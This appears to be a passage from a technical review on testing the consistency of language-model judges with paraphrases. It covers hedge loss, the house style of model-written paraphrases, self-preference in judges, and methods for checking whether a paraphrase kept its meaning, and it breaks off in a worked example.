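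Those figures also need caution because they cover more than lost hedges. More than a third of the source phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia". The fixed list includes "possible" and "may be" but omits other ordinary ways of expressing doubt, such as "there's a chance of". If the same list was used to find hedges in the rewrites, some of the "definite" statements may have been hedged in words that weren't on it.

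Clinicians' corrections suggest the same thing. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares notes that AI systems drafted from medical consultations with the final versions clinicians approved. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them. They may have been correcting overconfident drafts, but they may also have been more cautious than the original conversation.

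### Dropped limits of scope

A sentence can lose its limits of scope while keeping its hedge. "Standing desks may relieve back pain" is still tentative, but it no longer mentions the one firm or the six weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three changes:

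- a statement about particular or counted people becomes a statement about a whole category
- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense fact
- a description becomes a recommendation

One source text reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. Each of these could matter to a reader deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

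When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for plain summaries of 100 medical abstracts, 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries introduced a broad conclusion missing from the abstract, compared with 48% of ChatGPT-4o's and 71% of Llama 3.3's. They also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a digest aimed at doctors, which is a closer human comparison than Belem and colleagues had. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles.

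These rates do not apply directly to paraphrase tests, because a summary has to leave things out and a paraphrase does not. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier, though more recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that AI agents often merge findings about several outcomes into one broad conclusion, losing the differences in how certain each finding was. A tester who uses an abstract in place of the whole article can also lose caveats before the paraphraser starts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model and found that, in some fields, it usually read a paper's main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section.

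Readers respond to such changes. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people and two chatbots rate how widely 18 research findings applied, on a five-point scale. Each finding appeared in one of three forms: as a general truth ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge. The past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the general ones, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. These differences are modest but reasonable, since a subject whose rating changes when "reduced" becomes "reduce" may be reading the tense correctly.

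### Asking the paraphraser to keep the caveats

Telling the paraphraser to preserve hedges helps to some extent. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their scientific prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The bias toward raising certainty remained after the first two instructions, but the third removed most of it. The paraphrasers then raised certainty in 19.4% of cases and lowered it in 20.7%.

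An even balance of errors is good enough for some purposes. If a tester compares the average rating of the source texts with that of the paraphrases, a sentence that became too firm may offset another that became too tentative. But a flip rate counts each item separately. Suppose 20 of 100 paraphrases are firmer than their source texts and 20 are more tentative. The average change in certainty could be zero, yet a changed verdict might be justified on 40 items. The tester would have to find those items before blaming the subject for any flips among them.

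Du and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to add nothing and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. With this prompt, the share of conditions and findings that kept their level of certainty rose from 34–39% to 43–48% in rewrites for patients, and from 43–46% to 56–63% in summaries for other clinicians. Even in the best result, more than a third had a different level of certainty or no recognized hedge.

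When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models a vaguer instruction, not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of an overly broad conclusion nearly doubled, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the instruction than without it. The contrast with the other two studies suggests that a prompt should name the hedges to keep, but only tentatively, because the three studies used different models and tasks. Detailed instructions may also help. In the X-ray experiment, four of the five models distorted certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing. The simplification prompt included instructions to keep all the clinical information and add no interpretations, while the paraphrase prompt did not.

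### Possible causes

The evidence counts against the simple explanation that the distortion comes from randomness in how models choose words. When Belem and colleagues removed that randomness, distortion rose by 9–20%, mostly because more sentences became firmer. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for scope, where the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the least random setting. A tester who turns the randomness down may therefore preserve limits on scope but lose more hedges.

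Shortening explains part of the effect, since cutting "may" or "the evidence suggests" saves words. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But for several models, about 45–55% of the news rewrites within one word of the source's length also sounded more certain.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models make claims sound more certain when they agree with them. They asked each model for its view of the scientific claims and found almost no relation between those views and the changes in certainty (a correlation of about −0.1).

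Failure to recognize hedges doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash definitions of their five levels, and it classified 78.4% of 500 examples correctly. It had the most trouble telling "possible" from "probable". But when it rewrote documents for patients under the basic prompt, it preserved the level only 39% of the time.

Two explanations remain open. Models may have learned the habits of particular kinds of writing, such as the "Researchers have discovered" of science journalism. This would explain the high rates in the news task better than the results for plain paraphrases. Alternatively, training on human preferences may reward answers that sound decisive. Peters and colleagues found a hint of this when they asked which of four wordings would best report a moderately strong result. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective treatment"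 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek, however, mostly preferred "This study suggests", as people did. A direct test would compare the same model's paraphrases of the same sentences before and after preference training, which Belem and colleagues did not do.

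## Do model-written paraphrases share a style, and does it affect the verdict?

A paraphraser can keep every claim and hedge in a text and still change how it sounds. For example, "The bus is always late and I'm sick of it" might become "The bus is consistently late, which I find deeply frustrating." The complaint is the same, but the second version is more formal. A model's house style is the vocabulary, sentence structure and tone it tends to impose on whatever it rewrites.

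A model's house style creates two problems for a paraphrase test. Its paraphrases differ from their source texts in a consistent way, so a changed verdict may be a response to the added polish. Paraphrases of the same text may also be so similar that five of them test little more than one. Either problem can occur alone, since a model could write five very different paraphrases that all sound formal, or five nearly identical ones that keep the writer's own style.

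### Different writers, similar prose

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research paper abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. They scored each text's writing complexity and measured the variance of the scores. They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21–50%, so texts by different people became more alike. The variance rose in one of the 12 results in their main comparison, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

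The researchers also tested whether rewriting obscures who wrote a text. They trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to guess authors' traits from their original writing, then ran them on the rewritten versions. For political affiliation, tested on 710 congressional texts, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Random guessing scored 0.490.

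After the rewriting, the classifiers became more likely to label authors as Democrats, even when the authors were Republicans. If rewriting had only blurred the clues, the extra errors should have gone in both directions. The effect had a Cohen's d of 1.35, which is the size of the shift divided by the spread of the measurements. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

That number, a Cohen's d, measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the share of Republicans who received the wrong label. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, and because they had learned from human prose, they may have mistaken nonpolitical features of model prose for political ones. People might not make the same mistakes. Still, the result matters for anyone testing political bias. A tester might rephrase a Republican's argument, see a model judge rate it higher and conclude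 that the judge is sensitive to wording in general, when the judge was responding to a change in who the author seemed to be.

*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) describes the style of rewritten arguments in more detail, using 57 measures. Its texts include the essays about self-driving cars that Abdulhai and colleagues later used. The most detailed analysis covers a version of Llama 3.1, which on average merged sentences between 5.5 and 7.8 times per self-driving car essay but added fewer than 0.5 new sentences. It also used longer words and sometimes added headings or bullet points. When model judges rated the rewrites, coherence scores rose for all four models in the analysis, and persuasiveness scores nearly always rose.

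Huber and Niklaus asked the models to improve the arguments, which should make them more persuasive, so those higher scores are not evidence about paraphrasing. The style changes are more relevant because models make similar ones when asked only to reword, though a paraphraser might make fewer of them. Huber and Niklaus also noticed that Llama 3.1 copied some writers' stylistic quirks, so a model's own style does not completely replace the writer's.

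The evidence on tone is mixed. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models added emotional words, more of them positive than negative. In *CLEAR*, Llama 3.1 made the texts slightly more neutral overall, with average sentiment falling from about 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, although German texts became more positive. The studies used different models, instructions and measures, so a tester should check the tone of the paraphrases in each test.

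### Paraphrases that repeat each other

The second problem is easiest to see when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own paraphrase. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models do this for 15 rounds with 1,000 English sentences. The models tended to alternate between two groups of similar sentences, although the researchers had expected the wording to drift further and further from the original.

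In one chain, the source text described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a way to stop 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o mini had dropped "steamrolling", the most colorful word in the sentence, and the phrase had become "dominating the minority". It changed to "overpowering the minority" in the eighth round and back to "dominating the minority" in the ninth.

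Wang and colleagues measured this pattern by comparing each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier. Let Tᵢ be the paraphrase from round i, M the number of rounds, and d the edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the result from 0 to 1. The two-step periodicity is

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M

A model that returned to exactly the same wording every second round would score 1. The English scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased whole paragraphs, it scored 0.80, so texts two rounds apart differed by an average of 0.20, compared with 0.68 between a source and its direct paraphrase.

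The cycle persisted when the researchers chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models. A more elaborate prompt with instructions to vary the grammar lowered GPT-4o mini's score only from 0.80 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues suggest that different models favor the same kinds of wording. In support of this, the other models' paraphrases became more predictable to Llama 3 8B as the rounds went on.

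Part of the effect comes from how the researchers chose paraphrases. In each round they sampled ten and kept the most probable, which favors familiar wording. Choosing one at random or choosing the least probable both weakened the cycle, but the least probable changed the meaning more. Testers therefore face a trade-off, because the paraphrases that add the most variety are also the most likely to have changed the meaning.

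Later studies support the general finding, but not always the two-step pattern. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran chains of 50 rounds. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the chains usually settled quickly on one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue."

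With some randomness in the choice of words, the chains were much more varied. GPT-4o mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the type of text. After 450 rounds, 66–76% of its chains were still producing new sentences. But Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed by even a single character, while Wang and colleagues measured how similar the sentences were. A model could score well on the first measure by repeatedly making small changes to the same two sentences.

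In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a more recent model, GPT-5.5, to refine 50 research abstracts ten times each. At the least random setting, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. This result probably differs from Wang and colleagues' because of the instruction. A model asked to refine a good text can leave it alone, but a model asked to paraphrase it has to change something, and the easiest change may be to undo the last one.

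Most testers ask for several paraphrases of the same source text instead of running chains, but results from chains are still relevant to them. Wang and colleagues found that the ten paraphrases sampled in each round became more alike as the rounds went on. A model therefore seems to have fewer ways to reword a text that is already in the style of model-written paraphrases. If so, paraphrases of a chatbot's answer will vary less than paraphrases of a forum post, and a test of the chatbot's answer will be weaker.

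None of these studies shows that people would produce more varied paraphrases than models do. Cegin and colleagues found that ChatGPT used more distinct words than online workers, although people paid to reword short banking questions may have had little reason to be inventive.

Studies of text that models write from scratch also leave open whether model-written paraphrases share a style. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer models trained to follow instructions write news text with a narrower range of words and grammar than older models, while human news writing has stayed stable. But Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found that ChatGPT-4.5 used a more varied vocabulary than earlier ChatGPT models, although it used words less like human writers do. Both studies examined original writing, and a model that uses a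 varied vocabulary there could still reword the same sentence in much the same way every time.

### How much style can change a judge's verdict

A shared style can affect the verdict only if the models being tested respond to it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges respond to style. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordier, grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. The rest combined several changes, such as a flawed idea in confident language. Six models scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity.

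The study's measure of style bias simplifies to

average of |J(restyled version) − J(ordinary paraphrase)|

where J is the judge's score. For the four general-purpose judges it averaged 0.566. Style affected scores for clarity most (1.185), which is partly reasonable because a wordy description can be less clear. But it also affected feasibility (0.702), and an experiment does not get easier to run when someone describes it differently. Restyling also changed which ideas came out on top. It altered 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30, where the scores are presumably closer together.

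The same judges were poor at recognizing substance, giving the stronger of two versions a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs. A sound idea in plain language beat a weak one in persuasive language 55.4% of the time. These figures are slightly better than coin-tossing, because a tie counts as a failure. The judges also differed widely. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5 4B recognized the stronger version in 86% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 2%.

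Three features of the study probably make the style effect look larger than it would be in an ordinary paraphrase test:

- The restyled versions were deliberate exaggerations.
- Some of the changes were not purely stylistic. An overconfident version makes stronger claims, so a judge may be right to score it differently. Human annotators found that 97.5% of a sample of ordinary paraphrases preserved the scientific substance, compared with 87.5% of the versions with the most hype.
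- The measure averages the size of the differences and ignores their direction, so random variation in a judge's scores also raises it.

Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring did not reduce their average style bias, which was 0.581 with this instruction and 0.566 without it.

Formatting can also affect the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five model judges chose the markdown version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A paraphraser that turns a paragraph into a list, as Llama 3.1 sometimes did in *CLEAR*, could therefore raise a model judge's score without changing any claims.

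### Do judges prefer their own style?

House style could affect the verdict more when the same model paraphrases and judges. The best recent evidence that judges favor their own output comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with their sources hidden.

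A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best. To allow for this, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive result means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other models did. All eight models had positive results, averaging 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own answers most, by 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8 27B least, by 0.32. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. The models favored their own answers even without labels showing which model wrote each one, and adding those labels slightly reduced the preference.

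Ansari and colleagues suggest style as one possible cause, but their experiment can't separate the effect of style from agreement with the answer's content. A model that recommends a certain drug will also approve of an answer that recommends it, whatever the style.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference with writing style removed. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a ready-made list of 200, and then score one another's selections. The selections carried no model's phrasing, but each model still had recognizable preferences. After the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference was effectively zero, at 0.003 points on a seven-point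 scale.

This result fits the idea that judges respond to their own phrasing, but it doesn't prove it. Choosing story elements differs greatly from answering medical questions, and removing the text also removes the reasoning a judge might agree with.

Experiments that reword the answers give more direct evidence. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. They then had each model judge its own answer against another model's, focusing on cases where the other model was right. Replacing just two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer it. The same edits had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, so the edits had not simply made the writing worse.

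Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Their explanation is that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with. Both style and agreement seem to affect the judge's choice. In another experiment, the three larger models were more likely to accept a rival's correct choice when it came with an explanation they had written themselves.

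Paraphrasing can therefore reduce a judge's preference for its own work, but it doesn't reliably remove it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly found that its measure of self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B when the researchers rewrote models' answers in a different style.

These findings are a reason not to use one model as both paraphraser and judge. Paraphrasing a person's essay moves it toward the judge's style and may raise its score. When the model paraphrases its own answer, the style stays the same, and the score may hold steady for that reason alone. Using a different model as the paraphraser helps only as much as its style differs from the judge's, and Wang and colleagues' experiment with alternating models suggests that the difference may be small.

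### Human readers

Polish also affects people's judgments. In *CLEAR*, two reviewers compared original arguments with Llama 3.1's versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's version 79% of the time. However, they agreed on only 66% of the texts, and the rewrites were meant to improve the arguments. The shift in readers' ratings that Röttger and colleagues found is more direct evidence, since it appeared even when the model was simply told to rewrite.

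House style may sway model judges more than it sways people. Wu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.5 Flash three versions of each of ten abstracts: the original, the first revision and the tenth revision. It chose the tenth revision every time and gave it a perfect average score of 5 for clarity, conciseness and scientific style, compared with 3.5 to 4 for the original. No human readers rated these abstracts, but in *Judging the Judges* formatting affected human annotators much less than it affected the models. A tester therefore can't use a model judge to estimate how far house style will sway people.

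### Consequences for testing

A tester who compares a source text with its model-written paraphrase is also comparing the writer's style with the model's. Suppose a model judge marks 100 school essays and paraphrasing changes the mark on 20 of them. If ten marks rise and ten fall, the judge may be reacting to particular words or varying at random. If 19 rise and one falls, the judge is probably rewarding more polished writing. The flip rate is 20% in both cases, so the tester should also report the direction of the changes.

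Whether a higher mark is a mistake depends on the marking scheme. If the scheme rewards clear expression, a better-written essay deserves a better mark. If it covers only the pupil's knowledge of history, the test has found a real but specific fault, which is that polish raises marks. The test provides little evidence of how the judge would respond to a clumsier version.

Producing more paraphrases doesn't solve this problem if they all sound alike. Suppose that k paraphrases of a text each shift a judge's score, and that ρ is the correlation between those shifts, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. For estimating the average effect of rewording, the paraphrases are worth only

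k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, five paraphrases are worth about 1.19 and twenty are worth about 1.23. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured ρ, but a tester with several paraphrases per text could estimate it.

A narrow set of paraphrases also makes the test more likely to clear an inconsistent judge. Suppose a judge would reverse its verdict on 30% of the ways people might word a complaint, mostly blunt or slangy ones. Five wordings chosen at random from real people would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of including none that reverse the verdict. Five polished paraphrases might miss them almost every time.

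Ji and colleagues also found what appears to be a real case of a judge that is stable only because it gives nearly everything the same score. In one part of their study, a model specialized in reviewing papers had a style bias of only 0.078. The problem showed up only when two versions differed in substance, because the model never gave the stronger one a higher score.

The tester can widen the set of paraphrases by asking for blunt, chatty or clumsy ones as well as polished ones. The less conventional paraphrases will need closer checking, because Wang and colleagues found that less probable wordings preserved less of the meaning.

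## How can anyone check that a paraphrase kept the meaning?

To check that a paraphrase kept the meaning, testers can compare the two texts' embeddings, test whether each text implies the other, ask one or more model judges, or ask people. Each method sometimes accepts a paraphrase that changed the meaning or rejects one that kept it.

### Embedding similarity

The cheapest check converts both texts into embeddings and accepts the paraphrase if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. It works badly when a small edit makes a large difference to the meaning. Consider a line from a doctor's notes and three rewrites of it:

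- Source text: "The patient has had severe chest pain since Tuesday and takes aspirin every morning."
- Negated: "The patient has had no chest pain since Tuesday and takes aspirin every morning."
- Less severe: "The patient has had mild chest pain since Tuesday and takes aspirin every morning."
- Faithful: "Since Tuesday this person's chest has hurt badly, and they take an aspirin each morning."

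The negated and less severe versions each replace one word out of 14, and either could change the treatment. The faithful version replaces about half the words but should not change the treatment. Because an embedding represents the whole sentence, the two misleading versions are likely to get high similarity scores, and may score higher than the faithful one.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain", based on earlier research rather than its own measurements. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.96 between a long sentence stating that funding "may be available" for some grants and the same sentence with "may very well be available". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, so any threshold that accepted the original pair would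 also accept the contradictory one.

One explanation, given in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), is that embedding similarity mainly reflects topic. For example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have opposite meanings, but both are about the color of a horse.

Embeddings do respond to negation, but a change of wording can move them more. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compares two ways of rewriting a decision, reversing it with a small edit and restating it faithfully in new words. Average word overlap with the original was 0.715 for the reversals and 0.062 for the restatements, where 1 means identical vocabulary. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. In a controlled design that separated word overlap from meaning, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

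Negating a sentence changes its embedding, but thoroughly rewording it can easily change the embedding more. This is a serious problem for paraphrase tests, because paraphrasers are meant to replace words. A high similarity threshold will tend to reject thorough paraphrases and accept light edits, including those that reverse the meaning.

### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ana owns two dogs" entails "Ana owns a dog", but the reverse doesn't hold, because Ana might own only one. Checking both directions therefore catches details that the paraphraser dropped as well as details it added. Testers usually use a classifier that estimates the probability of entailment. If E is that probability and τ is the threshold, the paraphrase passes when

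E(x → p(x)) ≥ τ and E(p(x) → x) ≥ τ

Alkaeed and colleagues used this check on medical exam questions. GPT-4o mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 questions, each with a different kind of change, such as plainer language or the passive voice. Three entailment classifiers then compared every version with its source. A version passed if at least two classifiers put the probability of entailment at 0.85 or higher in both directions, with a low probability of contradiction. Of the 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed. Two model judges and a clinician reviewed the versions that passed, and the clinician accepted 1,761.

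The clinician's 99% approval suggests that few bad paraphrases got through. But the clinician did not review the 224 paraphrases the classifiers rejected, so the study doesn't show how many of those were good. The model judges' approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used those judges' verdicts to choose the 0.85 threshold.

Questions are also hard to check, because a question is neither true nor false and so can't strictly entail anything. An entailment classifier will still return a score for two questions, but a tester needs to confirm that the score reflects whether they mean the same thing.

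### Model judges

A model judge can check paraphrases against a definition of equivalence written for the task. For example, Sadanandan and Behzadan told GPT-5-mini to accept two questions as equivalent only if they would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray.

The judge rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that reworded a question using negation. For example, a model given an X-ray of a collapsed lung should answer yes to "Is there a collapsed lung?" and no to "Can a collapsed lung be ruled out?" These answers are consistent, but a test that compared them would record a flip. GPT-4 was told to preserve the clinical meaning when it wrote these paraphrases, so the instruction alone was not enough.

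Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed 500 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458. One of the two judges must have been wrong on each of the other 42. Their agreement on the 458 is reassuring, but both judges could have made the same mistake on some of those pairs.

A second judge helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that each of two judges misses 30% of the paraphrases that changed the meaning. Only 9% will get past both judges if their mistakes are independent, but 30% will if they miss the same ones.

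Faghih and colleagues added a second judge to their check of paraphrased math word problems. People then agreed that about 97.7% of the paraphrases asked the same thing as their sources, up from 92.4%. The second judge also reduced the number of accepted paraphrases, by an amount that depended heavily on the model. With one judge, each problem had an average of 8.44 accepted paraphrases. Adding GPT-5 reduced this to 7.30, and adding GPT-5.4 mini instead reduced it to 4.37. People had objected to fewer than 8% of the paraphrases accepted by one judge, so most of those that GPT-5.4 mini removed were probably fine.

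### Human annotators and the AUGMENT filters

Researchers usually evaluate automatic checks by comparing them with human judgments, but people also disagree with each other. *Say It Another Way* presents AUGMENT, a system that prompts models for specific kinds of paraphrase and filters the results automatically. To evaluate the filters, annotators judged whether each of 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded like something a real user would write.

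The filters tested the same three criteria with simpler tools. For meaning, they required an embedding similarity of at least 0.75. The table compares the filters' results with the annotators'. Precision is the share of filter-accepted paraphrases that the annotators also accepted. Recall is the share of annotator-accepted paraphrases that the filters also accepted. F1 combines the two. The last column gives the agreement between two annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

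| Kind of paraphrase | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | Human agreement (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.6 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Different prepositions | 88.7 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 0.76, 0.92 |
| African American English | 82.7 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 0.45, 0.59 |
| Synonyms | 66.6 | 90.6 | 76.8 | 0.23, 0.16 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 42.6 | 72.4 | 53.6 | 0.51, 0.33 |

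These F1 scores depend on how many of the paraphrases were good to begin with, so they are less informative than they look. If a share v of the paraphrases is good, a filter that accepts everything gets an F1 of 2v/(1 + v). For formal style, accepting everything scored higher than using all three filters. For voice changes, only 33–39% of the paraphrases met the criteria, so accepting everything would score between about 50 and 56. The filters scored 53.6 and raised the share of good paraphrases only to 43%.

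A paraphrase can also fail here without changing the meaning. Most of the faulty voice changes had broken the instructions, for example by also replacing a word with a synonym, and such a paraphrase might be acceptable in an ordinary test. Similarly, most of the annotators' disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural. A tester who wants to know how well a filter detects changes in meaning needs a separate score for meaning.

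Sorting the paraphrases by kind revealed effects that an average would hide. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, AUGMENT's paraphrases lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by only 0.12% overall, relative to its accuracy on the source texts, but formal paraphrases raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. On a set of questions about global facts, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose by 2.44% when the paraphrasers could reword freely, but fell by 4.44% when they used a formal style.

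Some of the largest differences came from voice changes, which lowered Gemma's accuracy on questions about disability by 7.34% and raised it on questions about sexual orientation by 3.1%. These results need the most caution because, if the filters performed as they did in the evaluation, more than half of the voice changes they accepted were faulty.

### Comparing validation figures

Other studies report validation figures that look much better, but they measured different things. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered exam questions in many ways, from adding typos to paraphrasing them. Its headline figure is that 99.8% of the cases checked kept all the crucial information. The table shows this figure beside those from two studies that tested only paraphrases.

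| Study | Texts checked | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | 2,400 questions with typos, missing words, or split or merged words | A model judge decides whether the question still has the same answer | 5 failures |
| Romanou and colleagues | Paraphrased questions | A model judge and people rate the quality from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.447 |
| Subasic and colleagues | Reworded instructions for model judges | Embedding similarity | 0.93 on average |
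| Subasic and colleagues | The same instructions | People rate whether both versions set the same task | 76 out of 100 on average |
| Faghih and colleagues | About 1,250 pairs of questions | People decide whether both versions ask the same thing | 92–98% yes |

The five failures in 2,400 are not evidence about paraphrasing, because none of those questions had been reworded. Even for typos and missing words, the failure rate may be too low. Three experts assessed a smaller sample of the altered questions and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. If the judge hardly ever reports a failure, most of the disagreements must be cases where the experts saw one. Unless the samples differed, the experts may have found failures in around 6% of the questions, compared with the judge's 0.2%.

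The correlation of 0.447 between the judge's scores and the human ratings makes the judge look worse than it was. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, so the correlation depended mostly on small differences between good and excellent paraphrases. The judge's score matched the rounded human average 83% of the time. But an equivalence check has to find bad paraphrases, and this sample had too few to show whether the judge would find them. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases it judged.

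Subasic and colleagues took their embedding similarity of 0.93 as a sign that the rewordings kept the meaning, since it was above the 0.80 threshold that researchers often use. The average human rating of 76 is less reassuring, because it could mean that every pair differed slightly in meaning, or that most pairs were identical and a few were very different. The prompts that asked whether a response was "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend" had passed the same checks.

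Subasic and colleagues also found that embedding similarity did not predict how closely a model judge's scores agreed across two wordings (a correlation of −0.11). They concluded that the judges were responding to features other than meaning. But nearly all the similarities were between 0.92 and 0.95, too narrow a range to predict much, and embeddings are a poor measure of equivalence. The human ratings would make a better test. If the pairs that people rated lowest also produced the most disagreement, some of the instability would come from paraphrases that changed the task.

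The figures from Faghih and colleagues are the most relevant to an ordinary paraphrase test, because people directly compared accepted paraphrases with their sources. On the math word problems, people rejected 7.6% of the pairs. If those errors were independent and each problem had eight paraphrases, nearly half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. A tester who counts any disagreement within a set as inconsistency would wrongly count many of these problems against the model.

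### Why a near-perfect score can miss lost hedges

High preservation scores can be compatible with the finding by Belem and colleagues that models often change how certain a sentence sounds, because a check detects only the kinds of differences it was designed to detect.

Suppose a paraphrase changes "The new timetable may have reduced delays" to "The new timetable reduced delays", dropping the uncertainty. If an exam question asks what the passage suggests as a reason for fewer delays, the answer is the timetable in both cases, so the paraphrase meets the standard used by Romanou and colleagues. The sentences share most of their words, so their embeddings will probably be close. The prompt that Faghih and colleagues gave their judge mentions intent, constraints, sentiment and assumptions, but not certainty. A judge following it could reject the paraphrase, but might not detect the change.

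Checking entailment in both directions should catch the change, because "may have reduced" does not imply "reduced". Whether it does in practice depends on how sensitive the classifier is to hedges. The surest approach is to name certainty explicitly as a feature to check, as Alkaeed and colleagues did in the rubric for their model judges, which also lists severity, timing and negation.

Researchers also define meaning differently. Belem and colleagues treat certainty as separate from semantic meaning, so they count "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" and "we conclude that X causes Y" as having the same meaning. A study that used this definition could truthfully report that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, even if the paraphrases dropped every hedge.

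A tester therefore has to decide which differences could justify a changed verdict, and check for each of them. The tester should check content before certainty, because Belem and colleagues validated their certainty judge only on pairs that make the same underlying claim. They suggest generating several candidate paraphrases and rejecting any that alter the certainty.

### How many flips are warranted?

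Even a good check can miss enough faulty paraphrases to distort the result. Suppose a paraphraser writes 1,000 paraphrases, and 10% of them change the meaning. The equivalence check rejects 70% of those and 5% of the good ones. The model being tested changes its verdict on 60% of the paraphrases that changed the meaning and 4% of those that kept it.

| | Changed the meaning | Kept the meaning | Total |
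|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Accepted by the check | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Verdict flipped | 18 | about 34 | about 52 |

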